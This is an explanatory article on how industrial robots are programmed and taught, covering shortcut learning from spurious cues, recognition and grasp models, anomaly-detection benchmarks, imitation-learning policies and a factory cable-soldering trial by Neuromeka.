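# How industrial robots learn to automate tasks, and how to correct one that has learned the wrong cue

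## What industrial robots repeat, and where learning comes in

An industrial robot is a machine, usually a jointed arm, that welds, assembles, packs or moves goods in a factory. Our World in Data's *New industrial robots installed per year* (2026) defines it as automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose and able to move in three or more directions. An engineer can change what the robot does by changing its software, and can fit a different tool to its wrist so that the same arm can do a different job.

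The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). More than 600,000 of them were installed in 2025, 11% more than the year before. Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume* gives more exact counts of 603,000 installed and about 5.08 million in operation. The federation's previous edition gave 542,076 installations for 2024, as the Daily Guardian reported in *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade*. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world's total, and the federation expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026.

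Most industrial robots repeat movements that a person recorded for them. Some now learn from examples instead, because the parts they handle vary too much for a recording to work. A robot that learns can come to rely on a feature that is irrelevant to its task. For example, it may pick the right part every day because that part has always come in a blue tray, and nobody finds out until the trays change. A *cue* is any feature of the input that a learned system uses to decide what to do, and a cue with no bearing on the task, such as the tray's color, is an *unintended cue*. Robots that only replay recordings do not have this problem.

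### Waypoints and the scheduler

To program a robot by waypoints, an engineer moves the arm to each position that matters for the job, with a handheld control or by pushing the arm, and stores it. Each stored *pose* consists of six numbers: three for where the tool is and three for which way it points. Between the poses the engineer inserts simple actions, such as closing the gripper or switching on a torch. In production the controller drives the arm through the list, pose after pose, and then begins again at the top. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, write that most robotic handling in factories still depends on such scripts, with little feedback from cameras or other sensors. (All of them work for Neuromeka, a Korean company, and the learning system they describe is its own.)

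A real job has several steps, and a scheduler decides which comes next. The scheduler is usually a *finite state machine*, which consists of a fixed list of states, only one of which holds at any moment, and rules for which event leads from one state to another. For example, a cell might pick up a part and put it in a press. In the state "pick", the arm runs the recorded picking motion. If a sensor in the gripper detects a part between the fingers, the scheduler moves on to "place". If it detects nothing, the scheduler goes back to "pick", and after the third empty attempt it goes to "stop and call the operator". The states and rules change only when somebody edits them, and an engineer can draw them all on one sheet of paper and check every branch.

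The method is reliable because the same list of poses produces the same motion on every cycle. If the part lies where it did during programming, the robot will pick it up. Faults are also easy to trace. When the arm hits the edge of a box, the cause is a particular waypoint or a missing branch, which the engineer can fix.

The weakness of a recorded pose is that it refers to a fixed point in space, so the arm goes there even if the part is somewhere else. How much this matters depends on the tolerance. Kim and colleagues worked on a station where a robot has to push the end of a cable through a hole in a circuit board, with a clearance of 0.3 to 0.6 mm. If the board turns by one degree, a hole 100 mm from the turning point moves by about 1.7 mm, several times the clearance. At that station, the motor cores arrive in random poses, the position of the holes differs from one unit to the next,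 and the cable bends while the gripper holds it. Dedicated machines already did the coil winding, circuit board dipping and welding on the same production line, but a skilled worker still did the work at this station.

Engineers can often handle variation better without learning. The older approach is to remove the variation, with a fixture that clamps each part in the same place or a feeder that turns all the screws the same way up. Where that is too expensive, a camera can measure how far the part has shifted, and a hand-written program can shift the waypoints by the same amount. Both methods work well for rigid parts with clear outlines. Cables are harder because they change shape after leaving the fixture, and depth cameras give noisy readings on things as thin or shiny as cable tips and solder pads. Learning is most useful for the variation that fixtures and hand-written programs can't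 handle.

### Recognising, acting and judging success

Learning can take over recognition. From a camera picture, a model can identify a part, locate it or detect a scratch on it. The International Federation of Robotics, in a position paper on AI in robotics, lists object recognition, sorting and barcode reading among the uses of learned vision. It also describes supervised learning, which means training on examples labelled with the right answer, as common in defect detection and quality inspection. The arm may still replay waypoints, with the model supplying only the correction. Kim and colleagues go further, using a model to guide the gripper as it picks up motor cores. The model estimates from a picture how far the gripper is from its target position, the arm moves, and the camera takes another picture. This repeats until the view matches the target.

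Learning can also control how the robot acts. The learned part is then a *policy*, a function that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into movements. Policies are usually trained by *imitation learning*, in which a person repeatedly guides the robot through the task and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces what the person did. Each recorded performance is a *demonstration*, also called an episode. A policy can instead improve by trial and error, called *reinforcement learning*, but the federation describes this method as still emerging in industrial settings.

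The last place where learning comes in is *judging success*. A scheduler can leave a state only when it gets a signal that the step is complete, and for many tasks no simple switch can give that signal. A model can learn from pictures of finished and unfinished work to tell, for example, whether a cable sits fully in its hole. Unlike a clumsy movement, a false report of success makes the scheduler move on with the step unfinished. In Neuromeka's factory trial, cables came loose after the system had declared them seated too early.

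A learned module can run under the scheduler instead of replacing it. In the Neuromeka cell, the finite state machine calls learned modules the same way it calls recorded motions, and each module returns a success signal or triggers a fallback. So a single cell may contain thirty waypoints and two small learned models, with only the models being a concern.

It is hard to say how many of the five million robots contain such a model. The federation's release does not distinguish robots that learn from robots that replay, and the closest surveys count companies, not robots. CNews' *Почти треть российских компаний тестируют промышленных роботов с применением ИИ* (2026) covers a poll of almost 200 Russian companies by the consultancy Yakov and Partners and the Russian arm of the robot maker KUKA. In the poll, 46% of companies used industrial robots without AI, 28% were testing robots with AI,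 and about 5% had gone beyond pilots. Chuang (2026), in *Physical AI targets factory assembly pain points*, reports a warning from the consultancy Deloitte Taiwan that only 3% of companies have broadly integrated "physical AI", the industry's term for AI that operates machines.

Computer Weekly's *Physical AI now mainstream as manufacturers scale AI implementation* (July 2026) suggests wider adoption, but the study behind it covers much more than robot arms with learned control, including warehouses, logistics networks, maintenance and quality management. The low figures are probably more accurate for the arms, although these polls count a company with one learned cell the same as a company with five hundred. Even Kim and colleagues, who have a learning system of their own to promote, call such methods "still mostly confined to laboratory demonstrations".

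### Training, and what a held-out test can measure

A model, in the sense that matters here, is a formula with a large number of adjustable values in it, its *parameters*. Before training, the values are arbitrary or come from some earlier task. Training needs a set of examples, each of which pairs an input (a photograph, say) with the right output ("cracked"), and it needs a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right one. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, xᵢ for the i-th input, yᵢ for its right answer and f for the model, training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over all N examples small:

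L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

For an inspection model, ℓ is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The loss is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 2.3 at 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. For a policy, the right answer is the movement in the demonstration, and a simple loss is the squared distance between that movement and the one the policy proposes. The training program works out whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

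The formula doesn't include the reason for an answer. If the input is a photograph and the target is the word "cracked", the model can learn any way of getting from one to the other that lowers the loss.

A low loss on the training examples might only mean that the model has memorised them. Engineers check for this with a *held-out test*, in which they set some examples aside before training and then measure how often the trained model gets them right. The test catches memorising, but it cannot catch a model's reliance on a wrong cue if that cue holds throughout the data, including the held-out examples.

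Suppose a foundry wants a camera to reject cracked castings. Its engineers photograph 500 sound castings on the line, under white light, and 500 cracked ones in the quality laboratory, which has a yellowish lamp. They train on 800 of the pictures, chosen at random, and test on the other 200. A model that looks for cracks might miss a few hairline ones and get 194 of the 200 right. A model that goes by the colour of the light gets all 200 right, so it ranks first on the test. But when the camera is used on the line, where all the light is white, the second model passes every casting, cracked or not.

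More photographs from the same two rooms would not have helped. A test can distinguish two rules only if it includes an example on which they give different answers. Here, that would be a cracked casting under white light or a sound one under the yellow lamp, and the collection has neither.

Engineers call conditions like those in the training data *in-distribution* and conditions that differ from them *out-of-distribution*. A held-out set drawn at random from the same collection as the training data is in-distribution, so the model's score on it is a good estimate of how the model will do under the same conditions. But factory conditions change when somebody replaces a lamp, knocks a camera, or buys trays from another supplier. A model that relies on the cracks has a fair chance of still working under a new lamp, while the other model may fail.

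### Shortcut learning

The foundry's second model is a case of *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a *spurious correlation* instead of the intended rule. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between an irrelevant feature and the right answer, and it may not hold in use. These definitions follow *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey by researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and other German institutes, which also states them formally. Training data can contain a spurious correlation without the model relying on it. The foundry's first model trained on the same lopsided photographs but used the cracks.

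In a manufacturing example from the survey, models meant to predict the quality of sheet-metal products from sensor readings prioritized the irrelevant speed of production over the critical forces on the metal. So the problem can also occur without camera images.

Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task and can't be determined from the data alone, so someone who knows the work has to decide which features should count. If a plant uses blue trays to mark urgent orders, a robot sorting orders by urgency is right to go by tray colour. If another plant uses blue trays only because they were cheap, the same behaviour is a fault.

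People also call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that had apparently learned to understand human language and answer questions. Careful examination showed that Hans was relying on the questioner's subtle facial expressions, and he could not answer when he could not see the person's face. As long as the questioner stood in view, the expressions accompanied the right answers, so another hundred questions asked in the same way would only have made Hans look more accomplished.

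## Teaching a robot to recognise parts, grasps and defects

A cell that takes parts out of a bin and checks them may need four recognition models in a row: one to find a part in the picture, one to work out how it lies, one to choose where to grip it, and one to inspect it afterwards. Each model treats the previous one's output as correct, so an early mistake carries through to the later steps. The models' training labels are also produced in different ways, which affects the mistakes they learn.

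### Finding a part and its pose

In *part detection*, a model takes a camera image, often with a depth image, in which each pixel stores the distance to the nearest surface. For every part it finds, the model outputs a name, a confidence between 0 and 1, and either a box around the part or a *mask*, the set of pixels that belong to it. People make the training labels by outlining parts in photographs. Engineers check a detection by dividing the area where the predicted and drawn shapes overlap by the total area the two cover, and typically accept anything above 0.5.

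A detector may miss a part that lies half under another, which matters little if the robot can take a different part first. It may also merge two touching parts into one mask, which is worse because the centre of the mask can fall in the gap between the parts, and the gripper then closes on nothing.

*Pose estimation* finds a part's position and which way it is pointing, which a mask doesn't show. It predicts a rotation R and a shift t such that a point x on the part's 3D model lies at Rx + t relative to the camera. In *BOP* (2018), which set up the standard benchmark for this task, a method receives the test image and either a 3D model of the object or a set of colour-and-depth images showing it in known poses. It must report the pose of any one copy of the object, since a robot emptying a bin needs only one part at a time.

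Labelling poses by hand is slow, because nobody can read a rotation off a photograph. For household scenes, *Latent-Class Hough Forests for 6 DoF Object Pose Estimation* (2016) calculated the poses from markers placed beneath the objects. This wasn't possible for parts in a heap, so the paper labelled those by projecting the 3D model of each part onto the depth scan by hand.

Symmetry also makes it harder to estimate a part's pose. A hexagonal nut looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees, so fair scoring has to count all six equivalent orientations as correct. A shaft with a small notch at one end is more difficult, because a pose that is wrong by 180 degrees fits the image almost perfectly.

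BOP now has a group of industrial datasets, which *IndustryShapes* (2026) describes. XYZ-IBD shows cluttered bins of reflective parts with little surface texture, many of them partly hidden. IPD has colour, depth and polarisation images of parts in trays and on conveyors. ITODD-MV adds more camera views to ITODD, an older set with 28 industrial objects in more than 800 scenes, as *FAST GDRNPP* (2024) reports. A published BOP score is often an average over seven "core" datasets, some of which contain household objects, so a buyer of a bin-picking system should ask for the score on the industrial datasets alone. Even that score measures only how accurately the system estimates a part's pose, and a grasp can fail when the estimate is good.

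### Scoring grasps

A gripper with suction cups often doesn't need an item's pose, only a surface the cups can seal against. A program proposes many candidate picks, and a model predicts the probability that each will succeed. The robot executes the best one it can reach without a collision. The cell records whether each item arrived where it should, and these records provide the labels for training the model.

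Amazon has done this on a large scale with its Robin robots, which lift packages from piles on a conveyor. The fleet handles up to 6 million packages a day, according to *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023). *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) presents the fleet's first learned predictor, a small model that worked from measurements chosen by engineers. Such measurements include the flatness of the package's surface and the number of suction cups in use.

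Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, trained a larger Amazon model directly on colour and depth images from about 275,000 recorded picks. There were roughly eleven successes for every failure, so a model that always predicted success would be right about 92% of the time but could not help choose between picks. They therefore measured the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 50% for random guessing. Their model reached 90.6% on 86,000 unseen picks, about four percentage points higher than the small model.

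Recorded outcomes cover only the picks that a robot attempted, so they can't show whether a model is right to rate an untried pick poorly. An earlier, hand-engineered strategy had chosen the picks in the first dataset, and it mostly went for items that lay in the open. On a separate set of randomly chosen picks, many of them on partly covered items, the model's AUROC was 85.9%. It rose to 88.1% after further training on about 8,500 random picks. Part of the original drop may have occurred because covered items are harder to judge, but the improvement after further training shows that the first dataset lacked data the model needed.

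Those figures all come from recordings, but Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) ran a trial on real robots in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*. Besides ranking the candidates, they trained a second model to shift and turn a proposed pick to raise its predicted chance of success. In test cells built to resemble Amazon's operations, they ran a million picks with this model and a million without it. With the model, missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, while picks that lifted several packages at once rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%. The paper's confidence intervals are narrower than a million picks can justify, but the drop in missed picks is more than ten times the ordinary sampling error of about 0.03 percentage points either way.

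The comparison group already used a learned ranker, so the trial measures only what the adjustments add, not the full benefit of learning. If the gain carried over to 6 million packages a day, it would prevent about 26,000 missed picks. The adjusting model learned from the success model's estimates, with only 1,000 real picks as starting points. If the success model overrates some kind of pick, the adjusting model will shift picks towards that kind, and only a count of real failures, like the one in this trial, would reveal the error.

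### Simulated images against real ones

Engineers can avoid most hand labelling by rendering the training images. A physics program drops fifty copies of a part's 3D model into a virtual bin, and a renderer calculates what a camera would see. Because the program placed the parts, it can output the exact mask and pose of each one, even those that are almost completely buried. The two programs can produce thousands of labelled images overnight, before the real cell exists. The engineer also controls the whole scene and can, for example, vary the tray colour in every image so that no tray colour is associated with a particular part.

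The weakness of rendered images is that they don't look quite like real ones. Oily steel reflects light in ways that are hard to reproduce, real depth cameras leave holes and noise on shiny surfaces, and real parts arrive dirty or slightly bent. A detector may learn to rely on the unnaturally clean edges of rendered parts. Testing it on more rendered images won't reveal this because they have the same clean edges, just as the foundry's held-out photographs didn't reveal the problem with the lamp.

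Real images have the right noise and reflections, but they are expensive to label, and they all show the same few trays and lamps. A modest number may still be enough. Wang and colleagues first trained their image model to fill in hidden areas of unlabelled pictures, then trained it on the recorded picks. When the first stage used only a public collection of photographs, the final AUROC was 84.4%. Adding 3,400 images from the warehouse raised it to 87.9%, and adding all 343,000 raised it to 90.6%, so 1% of the warehouse images gave more than half of the gain. This evidence is indirect because the alternative was ordinary photographs, not rendered ones.

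It is sensible to render most of the training images, add real ones from the robot's cell, and use only real ones for the final test. *Large-scale 6D Object Pose Estimation Dataset for Industrial Bin-Picking* (2019) combines synthetic and real scenes. Defects are harder to render than whole parts because a factory has a 3D model of its casting but not of the cracks that future castings may have.

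### Finding defects by learning only what is good

An inspection model can learn from labelled examples of good and defective parts, as the foundry's does. But a good production line makes few defective parts, and the next defect may look unlike any earlier one. *Unsupervised anomaly detection* avoids both problems by training on good parts alone and flagging whatever differs from them. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, a method that many later ones build on.

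1. Take a few hundred photographs of good parts and run each through an image network that somebody has already trained on everyday photographs. The network's own values stay fixed.
2. Read out the network's intermediate results. These form a grid over the photograph, and each cell holds a *feature*, a long list of numbers that describes the texture and shape of that small patch and its surroundings.
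3. Store the features of all the good parts in a *memory bank*. In the version of PatchCore in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), each image has 784 patches, so 200 to 300 images give some 200,000 features.
4. Thin out the bank. Starting from a few features, keep adding the one that lies farthest from all those already kept, until the bank has the desired size. This preserves the rare kinds of good patch, which a random selection could lose.
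5. For a new part, compute its features in the same way and measure how far each one is from the nearest feature in the bank. The largest of these distances is the part's score.

With P(x) for the features of the new image x and M for the memory bank, the score is

s(x) = max over p in P(x) of [ min over m in M of ‖p − m‖ ]

Suppose each feature had only two numbers and the bank held (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A patch at (1, 0.1) is 0.1 from its nearest neighbour. A patch at (4, 5) is 5 from (1, 1) and farther from the other two. An image with these two patches scores 5, and the second patch marks where the defect is. The full method also raises the score when the nearest stored feature is itself unusual.

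The line rejects a part if its score exceeds a threshold, which engineers can set without examples of defects. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) holds back one eighth of the good images, finds the value below which 95% of their patch distances fall, and multiplies it by 1.3 to 1.5 to get the threshold.

The score measures how unusual a part looks, not whether it is defective. A good part with a harmless stain scores high if no stained part is in the bank. If a defective part slips in among the "good" photographs, its features go into the bank and the same defect then scores close to zero. Missing pieces are also hard to detect, and Roming and colleagues' method often overlooks an empty vial or a wall plug with a piece broken off. The distance also counts differences unrelated to quality. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues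 (2024) found that a simpler distance-based model relied partly on fine image noise.

### The MVTec benchmarks

Most published results for this kind of inspection use datasets from MVTec, a German maker of machine-vision software. The first, MVTec AD, has over 5,000 images in fifteen categories of objects and textures, but it has become too easy a test. Roth and colleagues reported an AUROC of up to 99.6% for PatchCore, meaning that a defective part almost always got a higher anomaly score than a good one. The method in *NFAD* (2026) separates good from defective images perfectly in eight of the fifteen categories.

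*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder successor to MVTec AD, with more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product, including transparent and overlapping objects and extremely small defects. The best methods tested scored below 60% in average *AU-PRO*, which measures how much of each defect a method marks, averaged over a range of thresholds that keep false alarms under a set limit.

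Scores fall steeply from MVTec AD to MVTec AD 2. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, trained and tested a recent method on both datasets and got an AUROC of 99.7% on the first but 63.4% on the second. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, quote figures from the MVTec AD 2 paper that show PatchCore's AU-PRO falling from 92.7% to 53.8%. They warn that such gaps reflect harder parts and defects as well as changed conditions.

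MVTec AD 2 lets researchers separate the two, because MVTec photographed the same private test scenes under both regular and varied lighting. Roming and colleagues entered their PatchCore-style method in a 2026 competition on these images. The measure was pixel F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the method marks.

| Method | Regular lighting | Varied lighting |
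|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| Roming and colleagues | 57.4% | 54.4% |

Under the new lighting, the score of EfficientAD, another widely used method, falls by almost half. Roming and colleagues' method loses only three points, perhaps because they randomly brighten and darken the training images. Most of the remaining difficulty for their method therefore lies in the parts themselves. On metal cans, however, its score drops from 11.6% to 0.4%, so the 54% average is a poor guide for a factory that makes cans.

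Han and colleagues take up to eight images of known good parts from the current batch, measure how the images differ at each position, and remove that kind of variation from the features before scoring. This raised PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD 2 from 68.7% to 83.6%. On a dataset without deliberate changes in conditions, AUROC fell from 94.3% to 93.9%. The correction can't distinguish the effects of lighting from real differences between good parts, so a defect that resembles normal variation could become harder to detect.

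### How many rejects are really defective

How common defects are affects the mix of good and defective parts in the reject bin, but not the AUROC. If 1% of 10,000 parts are defective, and the system catches 95% of the defects and wrongly rejects 2% of the good parts, the bin will hold 95 defective parts and 198 good ones.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 95 | 5 | 100 |
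| Good | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 rejects, or 32%, are defective. Good parts outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly rejecting a small percentage of them produces more rejects than catching most of the defective ones. If the process improves until only one part in a thousand is defective, the share falls to about 4.5% with the same inspection system. For half the rejects to be defective at the original 1% defect rate, the engineers would have to cut false rejects from 2% of good parts to just under 1%. Raising the threshold to do this would probably let more defects through.

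Whether 32% is acceptable depends on what happens to the rejects. If a person re-examines them, that person checks 293 parts instead of 10,000, though the system still misses five defects. If the plant scraps them unexamined, it throws away 198 good parts. If an engineer saves them as "defective" examples for training the next model, two out of three of those labels are wrong.

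## Teaching a robot to carry out a task

A recognition model outputs an estimate, such as a part's position, and a fixed program can do the rest. A policy outputs the movements themselves. Teaching one from demonstrations goes in this order:

1. Decide which steps of the job vary too much for waypoints and hand-written programs.
2. For each of those steps, find one way of doing it that a person can repeat while steering the robot. The easiest way by hand may be very awkward by remote control.
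3. Record demonstrations. A person steers the arm with a 3D mouse, a virtual-reality headset or a smaller copy of the arm, while a computer stores the camera images, the arm's position and the person's commands many times a second. The parts should start in a different position each time.
4. Train the policy on the recordings.
5. Run the policy on the real robot, count the successes and sort the failures by type.
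6. Record more demonstrations aimed at the commonest failures, train again and go back to step 5.

### The imitation-learning loss

Let oᵢ be everything the robot's sensors recorded at one moment of a demonstration, aᵢ the movement the person commanded at that moment, and π_θ the policy with parameters θ. The traditional loss, as Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give it, is the average squared distance between the policy's movement and the person's:

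L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖ π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ ‖²

The sum covers every recorded moment, so a ten-second demonstration with 20 commands a second supplies 200 examples.

This loss causes trouble when people demonstrate the same task in different ways. Suppose the gripper has to go round an obstacle, and half the demonstrations pass 5 cm to the left of it and half 5 cm to the right. A policy that always goes right has an error of 0 on half the examples and 10 cm on the others, so its average squared error is 50 cm². A policy that heads straight for the obstacle is 5 cm off every time, so its average is 25 cm². Training therefore favours the policy that hits the obstacle, which is one reason to agree on a single way of doing the task before recording demonstrations.

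The loss also covers only the situations in the recordings. A policy can have a very low loss and still fail on the real robot, because the robot soon gets into situations that nobody recorded.

### How small errors compound

A robot's mistake changes its next input, whereas a mistake by the foundry's inspection model doesn't affect the next photograph. If the gripper drifts 3 mm to one side, the cameras show a view that appears in none of the demonstrations, because the person demonstrating the task never moved it there. The policy has no example to follow, so its next error may be larger.

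Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy chooses wrongly with probability ε in situations like those in the demonstrations. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar and every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step t has a probability of at most ε and spoils the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Adding this up over all the steps gives an expected number of wrong actions of at most

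ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the task's length. The bound in the paper is slightly looser:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and π* is the person's way of acting. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, a policy that recovers immediately from every mistake makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average, while the bound is 10. With 200 steps, the average is 0.2 and the bound is 40.

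The bound describes the worst case. Some problems do reach quadratic growth, but *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) traces it to the learner's inability to recover from mistakes, and many real tasks tolerate small errors. For example, a peg that lands slightly off-centre in a funnel still slides in. People can also record demonstrations that start from the policy's own mistakes, although *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cautions that the benefits may have less to do with task length than researchers assumed.

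If a job has ten separate steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Retries can achieve this more easily than better policies can. If the cell detects a failed step and repeats it once with the same chance of success, that step fails only once in 10,000 times, and the ten-step job succeeds 99.9% of the time. This depends on detecting failures reliably and on the cause not persisting. A bent cable, for example, is likely to make the second attempt fail too.

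### Predicting short action sequences

Errors have fewer chances to compound if the policy makes fewer predictions. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which trains a policy to output a sequence of commands, called an *action chunk*, at once. A transformer is a kind of network suited to sequences. The demonstrations lasted 8 to 14 seconds at 50 commands a second, or 400 to 700 commands each. With chunks of 100 commands, the policy makes only four to seven predictions in that time.

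In simulated tests, the average success rate rose from 1% with single commands to 44% with chunks of 100 commands. It fell slightly with longer chunks, since the robot doesn't react to anything while it carries one out, and a chunk of 100 already lasts two seconds.

Chunks also help with pauses. If the demonstrator stopped for half a second, the images at the start and end of the pause are almost identical. Because those images don't show when to move again, a policy that outputs one command at a time may keep the robot still indefinitely. A chunk that spans the pause also contains the commands to start moving again.

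Engineers usually compromise by having the robot carry out only the first part of each chunk before the policy predicts a new one. Kim and colleagues' policy, for example, predicts ten commands, and the robot executes the first five. At 20 commands a second, the robot acts on new images every quarter of a second. Zhao and colleagues instead made a new prediction at every step and averaged the overlapping predictions.

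Zhao and colleagues trained a robot with 50 demonstrations for most tasks and tested it 25 times on each. It put a battery into a remote control in 96% of runs and a shoe onto a model foot in 92%, but threaded a cable tie in only 20%. It completed the first of the cable-tie task's three stages in 92% of runs and the first two in 40%. The tie was hard to locate in the images because both it and the table were black.

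### Diffusion and flow matching

A policy that predicts actions in chunks can still average a left turn and a right turn into a path that causes a collision. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by borrowing a method from image generators. The policy starts with random numbers and removes noise from them in steps until a usable action sequence remains.

To train it, a program takes a recorded sequence A, adds random noise n of a strength set by k, and gives the network the noisy sequence along with the sensor readings O. The network has to output the noise that the program added:

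L = ‖ n − n_θ(O, A + n, k) ‖²

On the robot, the process starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step. In the obstacle example, the random starting point happens to lie closer to one of the two routes. Each step tends to move it closer to that route, so the result is a left or right turn rather than the average of the two. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used only ten steps on the real robot, which took 0.1 seconds on a graphics card.

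*Flow matching* does the same job with simpler formulas. Training mixes a recorded action a with noise z in a random proportion t between 0 and 1, and the network b_θ learns the direction from the noise to the action:

x = t a + (1 − t) z

L = ‖ b_θ(x, t, o) − (a − z) ‖²

Suppose the recorded movement is 10 mm, the noise is 2 mm and t is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 mm, and the network should output 10 − 2 = 8 mm. On the robot, the program starts from new noise and takes, say, nine steps, adding a ninth of the network's output each time. From 2 mm, nine steps of 8/9 mm lead to 10 mm. *ACG* (2025) describes the same method for whole action chunks.

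Pan and colleagues found evidence against the common explanation that these methods succeed because they can handle several valid ways to do a task. They trained the same networks with flow matching and with the plain squared loss on 28 benchmarks. The two did about equally well on most tasks, and flow matching was clearly better only on a few that needed high precision. On one of these, hanging a tool on a frame, it succeeded 78% of the time, against 58% for the plain loss. But when the researchers replaced the policy's sampled movement with the average of 64 samples, success fell only from 80% to 76%. It should have fallen much further if the samples had included two distinct routes.

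They concluded that the advantage comes from computing the movement in several steps and adding noise during training. A two-step method they built on this principle did about as well as flow matching. The choice of network and the chunk length mattered more than the choice of loss, so a factory should settle those first. High precision doesn't always require flow matching. Kim and colleagues used neither flow matching nor diffusion for their cable insertion, where the clearance is under a millimetre.

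### Vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "insert the cable into the corresponding hole", and outputs robot actions. It is built on a *backbone*, a model already trained on images and text.

*π0* (2024) describes a VLA whose backbone is PaliGemma, an image-and-text model from Google. Encoders turn the camera images into the same kind of lists of numbers that the backbone uses for words, so the backbone can process the images and the instruction together. A smaller network, the *action expert*, then produces an action chunk by flow matching. It has 300 million parameters and is trained from scratch. The whole model has 3.3 billion parameters, about forty times as many as ACT.

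*Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) describes how π0's developers first trained the model on recordings from seven robot configurations and more than 68 tasks. A user then *fine-tunes* the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of demonstrations of one task. The hope is that the model has already learned enough about objects and movement that a factory needs to supply only a few demonstrations.

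Generating actions quickly is difficult because the action expert has to run several times for each chunk. Some VLAs avoid this repetition by generating actions one piece at a time, as a language model generates words. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) cites FAST, a method that shortens this process by compressing the action sequence. π0's successors include π0.5 and π0.7, the latter cited in *MOSS* (2026). The factory results below are for π0.5, so they may understate what the newest models can do.

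A VLA isn't always better than a small policy. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compared several VLAs with ACT on a low-cost arm, giving each policy 20 trials on each of four tasks. π0.5 had the highest overall success rate, but SmolVLA succeeded in 32.5% of its trials and ACT in 33.75%, a difference of one trial in 80. No policy exceeded 10% on a task that involved sorting objects by colour.

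### Neuromeka: learning only the variable steps

Besides the recorded motions under their scheduler, Kim and colleagues used imitation learning to insert a cable and bring the soldering iron to it. They also trained a separate controller to position the gripper over a motor core.

| Learned step | Recordings | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning the gripper | 8 | 8 min 11 s |
| Inserting a cable | 185 | 19 min 34 s |
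| Bringing the iron to the joint | 50 | 3 min 57 s |

For the gripper, the operator started with the arm in the correct pose and steered it around at random. The right answer for every image is the movement back to the starting pose. A program can calculate that movement, so eight recordings supplied plenty of examples. For the cables, a small additional model finds the three holes in the circuit board. The policy then receives the target hole's coordinates and a 60-by-60-pixel crop around it instead of the whole picture. The holes look much alike in these crops, so demonstrations on one hole also help with the others. A force sensor under the motor detects a stuck cable, and the robot pulls back 2.5 to 4 mm and tries again.

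On the production line, the cell made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. That time excludes three stoppages, one for jammed solder and two because the operator forgot to load cables. Excluding safety pauses, the cell took an average of 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers.

The robot succeeded in 322 of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, or 99.4%. Each motor has three joints, one of them on a black cable. Both failures were on black cables, so two of the 108 motors needed a repair and 98.1% did not. Kim and colleagues' summary gives the 99.4% as a product-level pass rate, but it is the rate per joint. The successes include about three cases in which the robot ran out of time, threw the cable away and inserted a new one.

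Both failures happened the same way. The policy outputs a probability that the cable is fully inserted, and the scheduler ends the step when this passes 0.95. The cable tip first caught on the edge of the hole, and the robot kept pushing until the bent cable snapped in and vibrated. The cable was fully inserted for a moment, which triggered the success signal. The scheduler stopped the movement at once, and the cable settled partway out and came loose during later handling. Kim and colleagues now require the success signal to last for half a second. This change worked in staged tests but came too late for the production run.

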